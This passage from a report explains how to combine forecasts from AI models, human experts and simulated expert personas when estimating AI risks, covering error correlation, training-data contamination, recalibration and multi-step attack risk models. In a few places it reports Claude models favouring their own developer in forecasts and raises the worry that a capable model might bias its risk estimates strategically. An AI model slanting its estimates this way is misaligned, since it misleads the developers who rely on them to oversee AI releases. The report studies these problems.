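In a later test on 1,173 new questions, the gain was about as large as before (0.0023), but the confidence interval included zero, so the result was inconclusive. More complicated methods, including one based on decision trees, did not do significantly better than the four-step method. When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the outside forecast first, the models became more accurate, but the possible gain from combining them with that forecast fell by about half. This is another reason to record estimates separately.

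### Which sources to include

The condition for a negative weight also helps with choosing sources. If we treat the panel's combined estimate as one source and a candidate as the other, the candidate should get a positive weight only if the correlation between their errors is below the panel's typical error divided by the candidate's.

Suppose the panel's typical error is 16 points. A candidate with a typical error of 18 points and a correlation of 0.9 with the panel is useless, because the correlation is higher than 16/18, or about 0.89. A candidate with a typical error of 22 points but a correlation of only 0.4 should get a weight of 25% and would reduce the panel's typical error to 15.1 points. A developer who ranked the candidates by accuracy would wrongly choose the first.

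Grok 4 may be a real example, since it ranked third on its own in the study by Aitchison and colleagues but was the hardest to replace. The best split of five forecasts was two from the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7.

Aitchison and colleagues chose the best of 101 possible teams using the same 113 questions they scored the teams on, and they give no confidence intervals. They consider the ranking of the models' contributions reliable but the exact sizes only indicative. Without confidence intervals, even the ranking is uncertain. A developer could test the ranking by choosing a team on older questions and scoring that team on newer ones.

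Asking the same model again is a poor substitute for adding a different one. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the weights of people and objects from photographs. They asked each model 15 times per photograph at each of five temperatures, settings that control how random the answers are. The median of those 225 answers was no better than a median based on each model's answers at the lowest temperature.

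The three models' median beat 68% of individual answers on average. In one example, two of the models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high, so their errors partly cancelled. These were older models estimating quantities from images, so the result may not carry over to forecasting. But it is consistent with the Fermi study, in which thirty answers from one model were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones.

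### When the track record misleads

A model that saw the answers to past questions during training will look more accurate than it is and get too much weight. Suppose model A's errors on new questions have a variance of 0.20, model B's have 0.16, and their covariance is 0.144. Giving A a weight of 22% minimises the combined error variance. But if A had memorised the answers to 40% of the past questions and made no error on them, its measured variance would be 0.12 and the measured covariance 0.086, and the same calculation would give A 69%. On new questions, that weighting would produce an error variance of 0.172, which is worse than using B alone.

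Douven's data show that contamination can be large enough to matter. The models were between 5 and 26 percentage points more accurate on questions that resolved before their training cutoffs than on later ones. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of 15 on the original questions but ninth on the uncontaminated ones, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. With 94 questions, some of this change in rank is due to chance.

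Answers can also leak through what a model reads when it forecasts, such as a search result published after the forecast date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* distinguishes these leaks from leaks through training data. The safest track record is a set of forecasts the developer recorded before the outcomes were known. If the developer has to test models on old questions, the questions should have resolved after the latest training cutoff of any model on the panel, and the search tool should return only material from before the forecast date.

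Clemen and Winkler (1986) pointed out that more past data makes weights more stable only if the process that produces the errors stays the same. A model update can change that process, and older data can then be misleading. *Forecast combinations* describes the usual responses, which are to use only recent questions or to give them more weight, but a short window makes the estimated weights noisy again.

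When a company replaces an AI model with a new version, its accuracy and its correlation with the rest of the panel can change abruptly, so the old version's record may not apply to the new one. The developer could run the new version on the old questions, but its training data may include the answers. A new version therefore often starts with almost no clean record, even if its predecessor made hundreds of forecasts.

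Group weights lessen this problem. The developer can start the new version at the weight of the models' group and shift toward a separate weight only as new outcomes arrive. Under the n/(n + 50) rule, a version with 10 new outcomes would get one sixth of its weight from its own record and the rest from the group's. The group weight also needs occasional updating, because models have improved much faster than human forecasters.

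### Correcting a shared bias

Positive weights cannot remove a bias that all the sources share, such as the lean toward "yes" in Spiro's three models. To remove it, the developer has to recalibrate the forecasts by adjusting them to match past outcomes.

A common method is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to past outcomes:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds.

The number a shifts all forecasts up or down, and b moves them toward 50% or away from it. With a = −0.5 and b = 0.8, a forecast of 60% becomes 46%, while a forecast of 5% hardly changes. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* lists this kind of correction as a worthwhile adjustment for AI forecasting systems. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits any rising curve, but it needs more data. Tiwari and colleagues tried both methods on the outside forecasts and got almost identical results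 (0.0757 and 0.0756).

Recalibration can help more than good weights. GPT-4o's lean in Spiro's study accounts for 0.014 of its Brier score of 0.183, so removing it would have improved the score by about 8%. That figure is optimistic, because a developer would not know the lean exactly. But a lean is easier to estimate than a set of weights, because it is one number instead of many. If outcomes are scarce, the developer can fit one correction for all the models instead of one for each.

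The correction must be fitted to similar questions. On older technology questions, Spiro's models leaned about twice as far toward "yes" as they did overall. A correction fitted to all topics would have left much of that bias in place.

A correction must also be based on more than one or two outcomes. In the Active Site trial, dividing the odds of the superforecasters' median forecast by about 3.5 would have made it right. But the novices failed partly because they got bad advice, some of which newer models no longer give. A developer who applied the same correction to a forecast for a trial of a 2026 model could underestimate the risk, even if the original forecast was accurate.

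## What can be done when the correlation cannot be estimated?

Estimating weights and error correlations requires past questions with known answers, and few AI safety questions have them. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and domain experts about long-term threats, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes. Those 38 are short-term questions on subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy.

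Thirty-eight outcomes are too few to measure a correlation well. If two sources' errors had a measured correlation of 0.5 on 38 unrelated questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.7.

For rare events, a track record can even favor the worse forecasters. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* (2023) gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It takes 50 years to happen on average, and until then forecasters who say about 0% have better records than those who correctly say 2%. Those years also provide no evidence about whether the sources' errors are dependent. While the outcome is always "no", each source's error equals its forecast, so the error correlation shows only whether the forecasts rise and fall together.

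Short-term accuracy may not settle long-term disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions, so the results give little reason to prefer either group where they disagree about catastrophes. The choice of forecasters also matters. *Hurdles* notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety was relatively bullish on transformative change from AI, while the forecasters in the Institute's existential risk survey were more bearish.

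### Do correlations carry over to questions about AI?

A developer could use a correlation measured on questions about politics or sport, but no study seems to have checked whether the same sources' errors are equally correlated on questions about AI risk. There is reason to expect a difference, because the models have learned from many of the same texts about AI and their developers have trained them in how to talk about it.

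Models share some errors specific to the subject of AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models to estimate salaries for AI jobs and for closely matched jobs outside AI. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% on average and the others by 3.5%, and the difference was in the same direction for all 11. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by 10.2%, although the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more. These estimates are not about risk, but they show that a correction fitted to other subjects can leave an AI-specific bias in place.

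Human forecasters may share a different error about AI. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Some experts dispute that forecasting AI poses a special problem, and several misses in a row may have one common cause. Still, on older technology questions, Spiro's models and the Metaculus crowd had given "yes" far too high a probability. A developer who used that bias to correct forecasts of AI progress would have moved them in the wrong direction.

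Other errors differ between companies' models. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop, on behalf of a user considering investing in a named AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their own developer, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The researchers developed their tests mainly on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair comparison of the companies. But they suggest that models' errors could be less alike on a question about a particular company's model than on a neutral one. A developer can check for this bias by changing only the company's name in the question.

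The closest evidence on AI research itself comes from Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They asked five frontier models to predict how 269 changes to machine-learning code would alter a score. When the score rose by 2 standard deviations, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted a rise of about 1.2 and the worst, Kimi K3, about 0.5. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate how much the score changes.

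But anyone with imperfect information should predict smaller changes than the largest ones that occur. A better test of bias is how much the actual change rises for each unit of predicted change. For Opus 5.5, the predictions rise by 0.61 for each unit of actual change, and R², the share of variance explained, is 0.49, so the actual change rises by 0.49/0.61, or 0.80, for each unit of predicted change. For the other four models, it rises by between 0.62 and 0.72. These values are all below 1, so all five models share the error of predicting changes that are too large for what they know.

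The study found no sign that models favoured their own ideas, so a company bias like the one in *Value Leakage* doesn't appear in answers to every question about AI. Such experiments are a promising source of evidence on correlation because they concern AI and have quick, measurable outcomes. However, predicting the result of a training run is very different from predicting whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

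### Test questions from the same field

Roger Cooke's classical model, from the late 1980s, is a method for weighting experts on questions that won't resolve in time. Analysts have used it in nuclear safety, volcanology and public health. Each expert also answers test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For example, a panel on laboratory risk could predict the results of finished but unpublished trials.

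The experts usually answer with ranges. For the share of novices who will complete a task, an expert might give three values that the true share has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the scale into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

The first of Cooke's two scores, statistical accuracy, measures how well the true answers fit those shares. With N test questions, the analyst calculates

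2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)],

where each s is the share of true answers in one interval. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance (a p-value, from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom).

Suppose that on ten questions, three answers fall below an expert's range, three fall above it and two fall in each of the two middle intervals. The formula gives 15.0, and the expert's score is 0.002. Another expert, with one answer below the range, four in one middle interval, five in the other and none above the range, scores 0.68.

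The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges. It measures how far the expert's distribution departs from a vague background distribution that the analyst chooses. Without it, an expert could do well by giving very wide ranges. The analyst drops experts whose statistical accuracy is below a threshold and weights the rest in a linear pool by the product of their two scores. Statistical accuracy usually dominates the product, because it can vary by a factor of hundreds or more, as in the example.

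The method's record shows why testing experts is worthwhile. In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of 320 experts had statistical accuracy below 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001, but 25 of the 33 panels had at least one expert with an acceptable score. Asking experts to rate one another is a poor substitute for testing, because in the few studies that tried it, the experts' rankings of their colleagues were negatively correlated with performance.

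Performance weights had the best combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, against three for equal weights and four for another simple average. Critics such as Robert Clemen have objected to comparisons that test the weights on the same questions used to set them, since performance weights almost always look good on those questions. Supporters responded by fitting the weights on some test questions and scoring them on the rest. Performance weights still beat equal weights overall, though their statistical accuracy fell. The size of the advantage depends on how the analyst divides the questions, and practitioners of the method have produced nearly all the data.

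Even clearly better results on held-out test questions would not show that the weights work on questions that never resolve. The subject of the test questions also matters. An early study found that experts' performance on general almanac questions did not predict their performance in their own field.

The larger problem for a developer with several similar AI models is that the classical model scores each source separately, without accounting for correlation, so three copies of one well-calibrated model would each receive full weight. The developer should therefore group similar models before weighting them. Most published studies are also unusable as test questions for AI models because of contamination.

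### Asking each source what the others will say

Another approach is to also ask each source what it expects the others to say. In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy introduced the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more support than people predict. Suppose a crowd puts the probability that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania at 65% on average, but expects others to say 75%. "No" then has 35% support, against a predicted 25%, so the surprisingly popular answer is "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also know that many others will get it wrong, while people who don't know it expect others to agree with them.

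Palley and Soll (2019) developed a related method for numerical estimates, called pivoting. Its simplest version is

pivoted estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction of the others' estimates).

To see why it works, suppose each source gives weight w to its private evidence and the rest to evidence that everyone shares. Each source expects the others' private evidence to match its own estimate on average. In a large group, the gap between the average estimate and the average prediction is then w times the distance from the average estimate to the value that the private evidence jointly supports. The full correction would be the gap divided by w. The developer doesn't know w, but it can't exceed 1, so moving the average estimate by the gap alone goes in the right direction without overshooting.

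The second question could help with the three AI models that started from 10% and each answered 50%. In the imaginary set of 1,000 models, a source answers 50% if it has raised an alarm and 1.2% otherwise. A source that has raised an alarm should expect an independent source to do the same half the time, and so to answer 25.6% on average. If all the sources are reading the same report, it should expect the others to answer 50% too.

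| How the three models reached 50% | Predicted answer of another model | Pivoted estimate | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | 26% | 74% | 98.8% |
| A shared alarm 60% of the time | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| One shared report | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The same three answers now lead to different estimates, without data on past outcomes. The correction is too small when the evidence is separate, and it is accurate in the middle row partly by luck.

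The method requires each source to know roughly what evidence the others have. A language model may assume that another model would give the same answer it does. If so, all three would predict 50% even if their evidence were separate, and pivoting would change nothing. An expert who wrongly believes that nobody else has read a report would cause the opposite error.

Pivoting is also less reliable with small panels, because it relies on random errors cancelling. If the random errors in the estimates and the predictions are unrelated and equally large, pivoting multiplies the variance from noise by five. With three sources and random errors of 10 percentage points, the plain average is typically off by 5.8 points and the pivoted estimate by 12.9. Pivoting is then worthwhile only if it removes more error from shared evidence than it adds from noise.

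Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tried a version of the surprisingly popular method on three AI models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, and the researchers compared ways of combining the marks on 608 of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human marks and 0 is chance agreement, the surprisingly popular version scored 0.48 at Cambridge, compared with 0.62 for a plain mean. At the other two universities, it scored about 0.04 lower than the mean.

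However, this was not a fair test of the original idea, because the researchers never asked the models to predict one another. Each model gave a probability for every permitted mark, and the researchers averaged these distributions and chose the most probable mark. The ranking also depends on the measure. At Cambridge, the surprisingly popular version matched the human mark exactly on 25.5% of assignments, while the mean did so on 10.4%, probably because an average often falls between permitted marks.

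The study is better evidence about the kind of panel that would make the original method hard to use. All three models marked too close to the middle. On average, they gave about 12 points too many to work that people had marked below 50, and about 12 points too few to first-class work. The models' errors still had correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 after the researchers allowed for the human mark. Some of that agreement may reflect real merits or faults that the human marker missed, since human markers often disagree too. But if models give such similar marks, a model's best prediction of another model's mark will be close to its own mark, and the difference between the two, which pivoting relies on, will be mostly noise.

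Weighting the models by their accuracy on a separate set of assignments, a simplified version of Cooke's idea, gave almost the same results as the plain mean.

### Preparing for the worst dependence

A developer who can't learn how the sources depend on one another can choose the rule that loses least in the worst case. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) define a rule's regret as the worst-case average squared gap between its answer and that of an ideal forecaster who has all the sources' evidence and knows how it is related. They assume that the sources are calibrated and share a prior the developer doesn't know.

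If any kind of dependence is possible, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.25, and always answering 50% already guarantees a regret no higher than that. The proof uses two experts who each see one of two equally likely signals. In an AI safety example, a new model is dangerous exactly when the signals differ. Neither expert learns anything from one signal, so both answer 50%. The two signals together would show whether the model is dangerous, but no formula can recover that from two answers of 50%.

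Much better guarantees are possible when the developer can rule out such cases. If one expert knows everything the other knows and more, but the developer doesn't know which expert that is, the lowest possible regret is exactly

(5√5 − 11)/8 ≈ 0.0225,

which corresponds to a typical gap of 15 percentage points. For the plain average it is 0.0625, or 25 points. The best rule is a weighted average in which each estimate p has a weight proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], or to the square root of that if the estimates differ by more than 40 points. Estimates near 0% or 100% therefore count for more.

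This rule guards against a poor Brier score but can greatly understate the probability of a rare disaster. For estimates of 0.1% and 10%, it gives 0.21%, while the log-odds pool gives 1.0% and the linear pool 5.1%. If the source that gave 10% was better informed, the rule understates the danger almost fiftyfold, but the squared difference between the two figures is only 0.0096. A developer who wants to avoid missing catastrophes would need a loss function that penalises underestimates more heavily.

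For two sources that are independent given the truth, Arieli and colleagues propose using the average of their estimates as a guess at the prior, then applying Bayesian multiplication. This guarantees a regret of at most 0.0260, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.0225. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) later reported a computer-generated rule that nearly reaches that limit. However, when two sources agree, the averaging rule's guessed prior equals their answer, so it treats their agreement as no extra evidence. It combines two independent estimates of 50% into 50%, but if the prior is known to be 10%, the right answer is 90%. Such rules are designed for people without a prior, so a developer who has a reasonable one shouldn't use them.

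Arieli and colleagues also prove that with an unknown prior, the lowest possible regret rises back toward 0.25 as the number of independent experts, n, grows. Their lower bound, 0.25 − 3√(ln n / n), is above zero only with about 1,000 experts or more, so the developer can't use it to assess a panel of five.

Often the developer knows roughly how reliable each source is but not how the sources are related. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) notes that Levy and Razin (2022) studied this situation, and de Oliveira and colleagues (2021) also studied decisions under uncertain correlation. Because equally reliable sources might all be copies of one another, no rule can guarantee a better decision than following any one of them. This approach is very cautious. Three independent alarms would justify a probability of 98.8%, but it assigns them the 50% that a single alarm justifies.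 Byun and Wilder's condition allows more than one source to count, but only if the developer can put an upper bound on the errors they share.

Rules that aim to limit the worst loss seem to bring little benefit on real AI forecasts. Peng and colleagues tested the two rules from Arieli and colleagues on 1,121 pairs of models. The rule for unequally informed experts matched or beat the strongest single model with 48 pairs, and the guessed-prior rule did so with 40. A plain average did so with 70, and weights learned from past questions did so with 315. A mediocre average result doesn't refute rules designed for the worst case, but it does show that combining forecasts works less well without a track record.

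### Varying the correlation

The developer can also try every plausible correlation and see whether the decision changes. The results below use the earlier formula for partly shared evidence, with a prior of 10% and three sources that each answer 50%. Here, r is the correlation between the sources' evidence given the truth.

| r | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.25 | 90% |
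| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 61% |
| 1 | 50% |

A developer who would delay the release for any probability above 1% doesn't need to estimate r, because the probability is above 1% in every row. If an emergency measure required a probability above 90%, the developer would have to argue that r is below 0.25. Judging whether r is above or below a particular value is often easier than estimating it.

We can find that value directly. If T is the log-odds of the decision threshold, the pooled probability reaches the threshold when

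r = [(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / (T − prior log-odds) − 1] / (n − 1).

Here the three pieces of evidence add up to 6.59, and moving from 10% to 90% takes 4.39. Their ratio is 1.5, so r is (1.5 − 1)/2, or 0.25. If the result is below 0, even independent sources would not reach the threshold, and if it is above 1, the sources would reach it at any correlation.

Correlation matters just as much when the estimates are reassuring. Suppose the prior is again 10%, three models each answer 2%, and the developer will release the new model only if the pooled probability is below 0.5%. The pooled probability is 0.07% if the three models' evidence is independent and 2% if they all share the same evidence. The developer could release only if r is below about 0.32.

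No single value of the correlation r is cautious in every case. A high r weakens alarming evidence, which lowers the estimated danger, but it also weakens reassuring evidence, which raises it. A developer who wants to avoid underestimating danger should therefore test low values when the sources report danger and high values when they report safety.

The prior needs to be varied too. If it is 20% instead of 10%, three answers of 50% combine to more than 90% only if r is below 0.08. If it is 5%, the limit rises to 0.36, because the same answers then reflect stronger evidence.

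How the models' errors depend on each other can matter more than the value of r. If the three models share a single alarm some of the time and operate independently otherwise, the pooled probability exceeds 90% only if they share it less than about 8% of the time. This puts the limit on r at 0.08 instead of 0.25. A careful developer would test both forms of dependence and require the decision to hold under each.

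Varying r also does not account for errors that are the same on every question. If each of the three models has exaggerated the strength of its evidence threefold, each piece of evidence should multiply the odds by 3 instead of 9. With r at 0.25, the pooled probability then falls from 90% to 50%. Given the shared biases about AI, the developer should test the effect of a common exaggeration or understatement as well as that of a common source of evidence.

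### Choosing between the methods

The methods need different information and can give very different answers to the same three estimates of 50%.

| Method | What it needs | Answer with a prior of 10% | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke's classical model | Test questions from the same field | 50% | Similar sources each get full weight |
| Pivoting | Each source's prediction of the others | 50% to 74% | Small panels, and sources that misjudge what others know |
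| Worst-case rule | Limits on the possible dependence | 50% | Discards real agreement, and may penalise the wrong errors |
| Varying r | A prior and a plausible range for r | 50% to 98.8% | The range or the assumed shape may be wrong |

Varying the assumed correlation, r, is the sensible first step, because it needs no new data and may show that the correlation doesn't affect the decision. If the correlation does matter, asking each source to predict the others' answers takes little effort, though the replies are weak evidence if the sources are three similar AI models. Test questions take more work, but they can expose a badly calibrated source, which reasoning about correlation cannot. Worst-case rules are most useful for showing how much of a conclusion depends on assuming some independence.

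A developer who still can't decide may get more from new evidence than from a better formula. If r is 0.6 and one new experiment points to danger, the pooled probability would rise from 69% to 95%, provided the experiment is independent of everything the models have read and as strong as the evidence behind one of their answers. Adding similar models could not raise the probability that far, however many were added.

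## What changes when a risk estimate joins several safety propositions?

The methods described so far combine several estimates of one proposition. Many risk estimates also join several propositions, such as that someone tries to misuse a new model, that the attempt gets through each of its stages, and that serious damage follows. A developer who multiplies probabilities for the stages has to consider dependence between the stages as well as between the sources of the estimates.

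### From steps to expected damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to build such estimates that borrows from nuclear safety and other high-risk industries. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind of attack,

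expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability of success is itself a product, with one factor for each step the attacker must complete. The cyber study takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of 14 aims hackers pursue during an attack, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords.

Suppose 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, an attack has five steps that each have a 40% chance of success, and a successful attack costs the victim $500,000. About 1% of attempts succeed (0.4^5), so there are about 20 successful attacks and $10 million in damage a year. If AI raises the chance of success at each step by 10 percentage points, to 50%, about 3% of attempts succeed and the damage triples to about $31 million.

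The baseline without AI comes from incident data, case studies and expert review. There is little data on how much AI helps real attackers, so experts estimate its effect. They take a task from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), assume it is the hardest one the AI can reliably solve, and estimate the chance that attackers with this AI would complete a given step. For each factor they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. A computer draws a value for every factor from these ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible results.

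### Dependence between steps

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the exact probability that all of them succeed if each probability is conditional on the success of the steps before it. The steps do not need to be independent.

Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of two steps 80% of the time, while the other half complete each step 20% of the time. Averaged over all attackers, each step succeeds 50% of the time. Skilled attackers complete both steps 64% of the time and the others 4%, so the overall chance of completing both is 34%. An attacker who has completed the first step is probably skilled, which raises the chance of completing the second to 68%, and 0.5 × 0.68 gives the same 34%. An expert who thinks of the average attacker at both steps would estimate 50% for each and multiply them to get only 25%.

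Dependence instead lowers the attacker's chance of success when only one of two routes has to work. If the two steps were alternative ways into a network, assuming independence would give a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, but the correct figure is 66%.

In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues ask experts to assume that the previous step succeeded. This assumption is enough if nobody reaches a step without completing all the earlier ones.

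The steps of an attack can depend on one another, and this would matter even if the developer had one perfect source of estimates. The sources on a panel can also share errors. For example, five experts who have read the same report may make the same mistake about a single step. Conditional questions address the dependence between steps but not the shared errors.

### Simulated experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one of the study's nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight, the researchers used simulated experts. They gave the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, which are written descriptions of experts with different backgrounds, and collected a set of estimates from each.

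A human panel and a panel of simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% lower than the human panel's figures, their product would be 97% lower. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was much higher, in places by more than a factor of ten, though nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth.

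The simulated experts also agreed more closely with one another than the human experts did. The total risk implied by their estimates did not rise steadily with the difficulty of the tasks the AI could solve, even though an AI that could solve a harder task was assumed to be able to solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that their difficulty ranking may be wrong, or that the human experts gave steadily rising estimates because they saw all the tasks at once.

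The personas can agree closely even when their estimate is uncertain, because they are all the same model reading the same instructions. Suppose the personas share an error of typically 20 percentage points and each also has a private error of typically 3. Their five answers will lie within a few points of one another, because the spread reflects only the private errors, but their average will typically be 20 points off.

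Ranges that are too narrow can also distort the estimate itself. For quantities, the cyber study uses a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6.

If the baseline damage has a best guess of $1 million and a range from $0.5 million to $9 million, the mean is $2.25 million. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes attacks slightly more damaging might answer $1.1 million, with a range from $0.8 million to $1.4 million. The mean then falls by half even though the best guess rises by 10%. Murray and colleagues believe that a similar effect helps explain two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce the total risk.

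### Scalable Delphi

In the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasoning and then revise their estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used AI models in every role, including the mediator who writes the summary, and measured how much the personas and the underlying model each contribute to disagreement.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the first round, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, so each panel looked almost unanimous, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, rather than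 by the final spread. In a related test, replacing five specialist personas with five general forecasters changed the panels' estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

Rival AI models can still make the same choice for the same reason. One question was about the average ransom, and according to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. On each of the two models, four of the five personas multiplied the figures and started from about $165,000. Their reading was defensible because the question was about the average across all successful attacks, but the researchers had intended the average among victims who pay. If a risk model also had a separate step for whether the victim pays, using $165,000 would count the 30% twice.

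With Claude Opus 4.1, only one persona read the question as intended and started from $550,000. During the discussion, it learned that it was an outlier and cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000.

The method does well on some questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz hid one success rate at a time from tables of AI agents' results on three hacking benchmarks, and a panel of five personas estimated it from the rest. The two models' estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 points, compared with 12 to 20 for using the average of the other agents. But filling a gap in a table of similar results is much easier than estimating how criminals would use a future AI.

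The two models' answers to that harder kind of question differed widely. The table shows their final estimates for the most capable AI in the ransomware study.

| Estimate | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts (product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

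The two models' totals differ by a factor of 19. Both panels mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so a developer could not have used their written reasons to decide which figure to trust.

Agreement between the two models doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of sea-level rise. Both models estimated that, with strong warming, melting ice sheets would add about 65 millimetres by 2050, while the human experts' median estimate was 120 millimetres.

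### A divided workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who had mixed views on simulated experts. Some worried that the approach is new and lacks validation, but there was also strong interest in testing it, because human panels are expensive and few people understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity.

Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the models that estimate the risk are of the same kind as those under assessment. The estimating models may share the assessed model's blind spots, and a sufficiently capable model might bias its answers strategically. Betley and colleagues found that Claude models were more optimistic about their own developer, which suggests that a developer should at least avoid using a model, or its close relatives, to estimate that model's risk. Jackson and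 colleagues would not exclude simulated experts, but they want human oversight and much more testing.

Workshop participants came closer to agreeing on another point, that the field should use several risk models with different structures instead of one. Similar results across the models should increase confidence, and differences show which assumptions matter. However, two models that take their numbers from the same simulated experts could agree for that reason alone.

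### How errors compound

Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection. Experts who underestimate the AI will therefore tend to underestimate the probability of several steps at once, even if they answer every conditional question as asked.

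To see how much this matters, measure each error as the natural logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the log-error for each has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a typical estimate is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6. Multiplying the estimates adds their log-errors. For n steps with standard deviation s and a correlation of r between the errors of any two steps, the variance of the total is

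ns²[1 + (n − 1)r].

Suppose a risk estimate multiplies five probabilities, and the error in each has a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural log units. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total error is 0.5 × √5, or 1.12, which is a factor of about 3. If all five share the same error, the standard deviation is 0.5 × 5, or 2.5, which is a factor of about 12. Even a correlation of 0.2 between each pair of errors raises the factor from about 3 to about 4.5.

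If each of the five steps has an estimated probability of 30%, the product is 0.24%. The one-standard-deviation range is 0.08% to 0.74% if the errors are independent, but 0.02% to 3% if the estimates share one common bias. The first range might reassure a developer who would delay a release for any risk above 1%, but the second shouldn't.

More sources can reduce some of this error. The table below assumes five equally accurate sources that each estimate all five steps. The developer takes the geometric mean of their estimates for each step and then multiplies the five results.

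| | Errors unrelated between steps | One bias runs through all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated between sources | Factor of 1.6 | Factor of 3 |
| All sources make the same errors | Factor of 3 | Factor of 12 |

If a single source has the same bias at every step, its joint estimate is typically off by a factor of 12. Adding four independent sources reduces the error to a factor of 3, but adding four personas of the same model may leave it close to 12.

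Shared errors also raise the expected damage. Suppose the estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success each have a normally distributed log-error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the expected damage is about 1.5 times the product of the three estimates. If the errors are identical, it is about 3.1 times the product, because cases in which all three estimates are too low add more damage than cases in which all three are too high remove.

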